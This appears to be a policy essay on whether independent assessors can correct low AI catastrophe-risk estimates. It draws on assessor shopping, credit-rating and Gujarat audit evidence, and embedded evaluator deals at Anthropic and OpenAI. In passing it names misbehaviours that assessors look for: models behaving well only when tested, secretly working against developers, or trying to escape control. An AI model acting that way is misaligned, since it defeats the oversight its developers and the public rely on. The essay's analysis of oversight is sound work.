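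Sacks has objected that the labs don't need permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He called Amodei's plan regulatory capture and told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

He is right that any lab could stop tomorrow, but a leader who expects less careful rivals to carry on may see no benefit in stopping alone. A law would slow the rivals too, so a worried leader who believed competition was the main obstacle would ask for one. But so would a leader who wanted credit for caution and did not expect the law to pass.

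The support of rivals makes it less likely that the proposal is just a trick to keep Anthropic ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and a leader benefits if everyone has to keep their place. Companies that are behind don't benefit from staying there, but they might still gain from holding back the leader or from rules that keep newcomers out, so their support is not proof of sincerity.

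Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But a month later Amodei disclosed that it had delayed training as well as general releases, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay supports Sacks's point that a lab can act alone, at least for a while, and shows that competition had not made every delay impossible, even for a company that had just sold $81 billion of shares.

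A law requiring every lab to wait 60 to 90 days would make it easier to tell whether competition was what kept the leaders from slowing down. A company that wanted to slow down would have no reason to seek an exemption or to argue that its newest model was too similar to the last one for the rule to apply.

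## Can outside assessors correct estimates that are too low?

Amodei's proposed law would make labs accept independent audits, and some labs have already let outside assessors in. An assessor with no shares in a lab and no hope of promotion there has less reason to underestimate the danger. But a lab that chooses its own assessors can select for low risk estimates, as it might with its staff.

### How a company can shop for an assessment

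Suppose a model has a true 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and its developer wants a report putting the risk below 5%. The available assessors are honest, and their errors are independent. Their estimates vary around the true figure in log-odds, as the five developers' estimates did in the earlier example, but they are more accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The developer informally asks each assessor for an estimate and hires the one whose estimate is lowest.

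| Assessors available | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at the expected lowest log-odds | 10% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Chance that at least one estimate is below 5% | 7% | 13% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the average (in log-odds) is below 5% | 7% | 2% | 0.04% | Under 0.01% |

With ten assessors to choose from, the lab has an even chance of getting the report it wants, even though none of them is biased. If it had to publish all ten estimates, readers could average them and would hardly ever be misled. So more assessors can make the published estimate better or worse, depending on whether the lab can pick among them.

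A lab can also shop for a lenient assessor without asking for a draft, because an assessor's earlier reports show how strict it is. Suppose that 100 companies each hire one assessor a year. Strict assessors write alarming reports in 40% of cases and lenient ones in 10%, and each type starts with 50 clients. A company that receives an alarming report changes assessor, and is equally likely to end up with a strict or a lenient one. The other companies keep their assessors. In the first year the companies receive 25 alarming reports. In the long run the strict assessors are left with 20 clients, and the number of alarming reports falls to 16 a year.

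No assessor in this example has changed its standards, so the fall is due to selection rather than incentive distortion. Selection favours lenient assessors whether or not they are right about the danger.

### What happened when a third rating agency arrived

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating, while investors read it for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business, and many policymakers thought more competition would improve it. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, grew from issuing fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

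Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, made use of Fitch's much faster growth in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average market share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in transport. Where Fitch's share was higher, Moody's and S&P gave more favourable ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to bond yields, which reflect how risky investors think a bond is.

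Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Agencies call safer companies "investment grade" and riskier ones "speculative grade". One of Becker and Milbourn's estimates used only S&P's ratings. Where Fitch's share was low (at the 25th percentile), speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years. Where its share was high (75th percentile), they were only 2.2 times as likely. If the grades did not predict default, the ratio would be 1.

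Becker and Milbourn doubt that companies shopped for ratings by dropping strict agencies. Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so a company that hired Fitch almost always kept the other two. One explanation they offer is that agencies try to be accurate in order to protect their future profits, and have less reason to do so when competition reduces those profits. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so a careless agency can keep its reputation for a long time, and a careless assessor of AI catastrophe risk could keep its reputation even longer.

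The study's weakness is that Fitch did not expand at random and may have gained market share in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year, and found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved industry effects that might have influenced both Fitch's share and the ratings, and found that the relationship between the two disappeared. It concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.

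The disagreement leaves it uncertain whether Fitch's arrival made ratings more favourable. It has less bearing on whether ratings became less accurate, because ratings can get worse at predicting default without becoming more favourable on average. For AI labs, the safest inference is that adding assessors can't be relied on to correct estimates that are too low if the labs choose and pay the assessors.

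A comparison by Strobl and Xia, cited in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), is further evidence that payment matters. It looked at two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

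### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on this problem, in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting factories there to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

The system's written rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Yet factories and auditors said that a report cost as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had evidently not taken them.

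Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine solid particles in smoke), when 59% actually did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which made them more believable than very low readings would have been.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system that changed four things:

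- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

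False reports of compliance fell by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. The researchers also measured pollution themselves about six months after the last audits and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator punished large violations most harshly. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment.

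Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully about factories under the new system than about factories that hired them directly, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors. Incentives had distorted the old reports, and the researchers corrected this by changing who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

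Because every factory in the new system got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could get round a higher fee with a secret side payment. Repeated measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients. A government that copied only the central fund might see a much smaller effect.

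The re-checks are also the hardest part to transfer to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but no one can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe this way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Assessors have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the existing tests. Assessors could still re-check narrower claims, such as how well a model performs a task or how much of its activity the company monitors.

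### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has reached the capability threshold for AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. This gives the company one more reason to decide that a model has not reached the threshold. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can demand a review at any time.

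Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone employed there. Teams that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies are also ruled out. These rules are stricter than the old system in Gujarat, but the company still draws up the list of candidates.

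The reviewers see a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct. Their comments may come too late to affect the decision, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before the reviewers receive the final version. The policy does not oblige the two officers to reverse a decision after a critical review. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

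### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a six-person team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its earlier risk assessments, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

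Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people. Six assessors among more than 5,000 employees can't watch everything.

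METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it free access to models and tokens. Even an assessor that takes no fee may find this access hard to give up, because its research depends on it.

In May, METR nevertheless published a review that criticized the staff survey behind Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic planned to revise its risk report in response, but METR kept its original review online and recommended that readers use that version, so they could see what METR thought of the report as first written.

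A second disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because doubling the pace of AI progress is one way to reach the AI research threshold. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

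METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate that falls just on the convenient side of a limit resembles the auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat. A single such estimate is not evidence of distortion, though, because an honest estimate can also fall there. The researchers in Gujarat could check for distortion because they had hundreds of readings and could measure the pollution again.

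The public learned how close the figure was only because an outsider had read both versions. But METR did not publish its review until November 5, almost four months after the date it assessed.

Readers also have to take much of it on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered.

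METR had needed far fewer in the spring, when it examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. Deeper access may make an assessor's view better informed but harder for the public to check.

Anthropic's treatment of METR is some evidence against assessor shopping. METR criticised Anthropic in May, and five months later the company gave it more access. A lab looking for a lenient assessor would probably have reduced its access. However, METR agreed both times that the risk was low. No embedded assessor has yet publicly called the risk of a catastrophe high and a lab's release unjustified, so it is unclear whether an assessor that did so would keep its access.

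### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI as well. The first agreements, which OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
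| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on models used only internally |

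OpenAI chose all four assessors. It can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

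Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of who pays for what. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI refuses, which makes refusing more awkward.

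The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not yet agreed on its terms. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to grant for the second. Factory auditors in Gujarat who hoped to be hired again had a similar problem, although Transluce receives no fee.

According to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. Such work could still make models safer by finding faults that OpenAI then fixes, but it gives the public little protection against a risk estimate that is too low.

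Critics objected mainly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved. These limits matter because employees know where the unexamined problems are, and a worried engineer may hesitate to speak if the company will know about the conversation.

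OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

If Transluce finds something alarming, its complete report, including the parts that the public can't see, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This avoids one of the problems at NASA, where warnings lost their content as they passed up the hierarchy. But the committee would still have to decide to act on the report, and the terms of the pilot do not require OpenAI to stop training or withdraw a model.

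### The labs' case for choosing their own assessors

Labs have serious reasons for wanting a say in who assesses them. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that assessors must understand how tests of advanced models can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Few organisations have this expertise. An assessor picked at random from a general list of auditing firms might approve a dangerous model or mistake a harmless result for a serious danger.

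Security is another reason, because assessors may see information that would help criminals or competitors, so a lab has to be able to screen them. The lab also has to work quickly, and an assessor who already knows its systems can examine a model while it is still in training, when some of the danger arises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

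These arguments support letting a lab reject an unqualified or insecure assessor. They don't justify letting it also make the final choice, control the money or decide when the work ends. A public body could keep a list of qualified assessors, let each lab object to a few for stated reasons, and assign one of the rest for a fixed term. The obstacle is that there are few candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas in AI one assessor, METR, is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

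The supply of outside assessment may grow. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in assessing AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in businesses trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent assessment. If labs paid the same sums into a fund that someone else distributed, assessors would not need to please a particular lab to be paid.

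Assessors independent of the labs could still be wrong. They may be selected for high estimates, like the safety researchers in Field's survey. They may also share the labs' mistakes, since they read the same research and use similar tests. The best protection against both problems is to publish enough evidence for people with different views to check the conclusion, which heavy redaction prevents.

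### Government institutes and the law

Amodei has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI lab, can't send them away. But official status isn't enough by itself. The British regulator relaxed HBOS's capital requirement four years before the bank collapsed, and many of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the American government felt pressure from the company.

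The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models with public money, and a lab can't replace either of them with a more lenient assessor. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when labs pay their own assessors. But both have relied largely on voluntary agreements for access to models before release, so labs keep some control over what the assessors see and when. Governments also draw on the same small pool of experts as the labs. METR, for example, works with the UK institute and advises the European Union's AI Office.

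American companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly independent audit.

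The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can fine a developer that refuses access. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice also promise to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer still chooses the evaluator for these routine evaluations.

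A law that only required every lab to commission an audit could therefore do little to correct low estimates. Gujarat's factories already had to commission audits by law, use certified auditors and change them every three years, but most of the factories that exceeded the particulate limit still passed.
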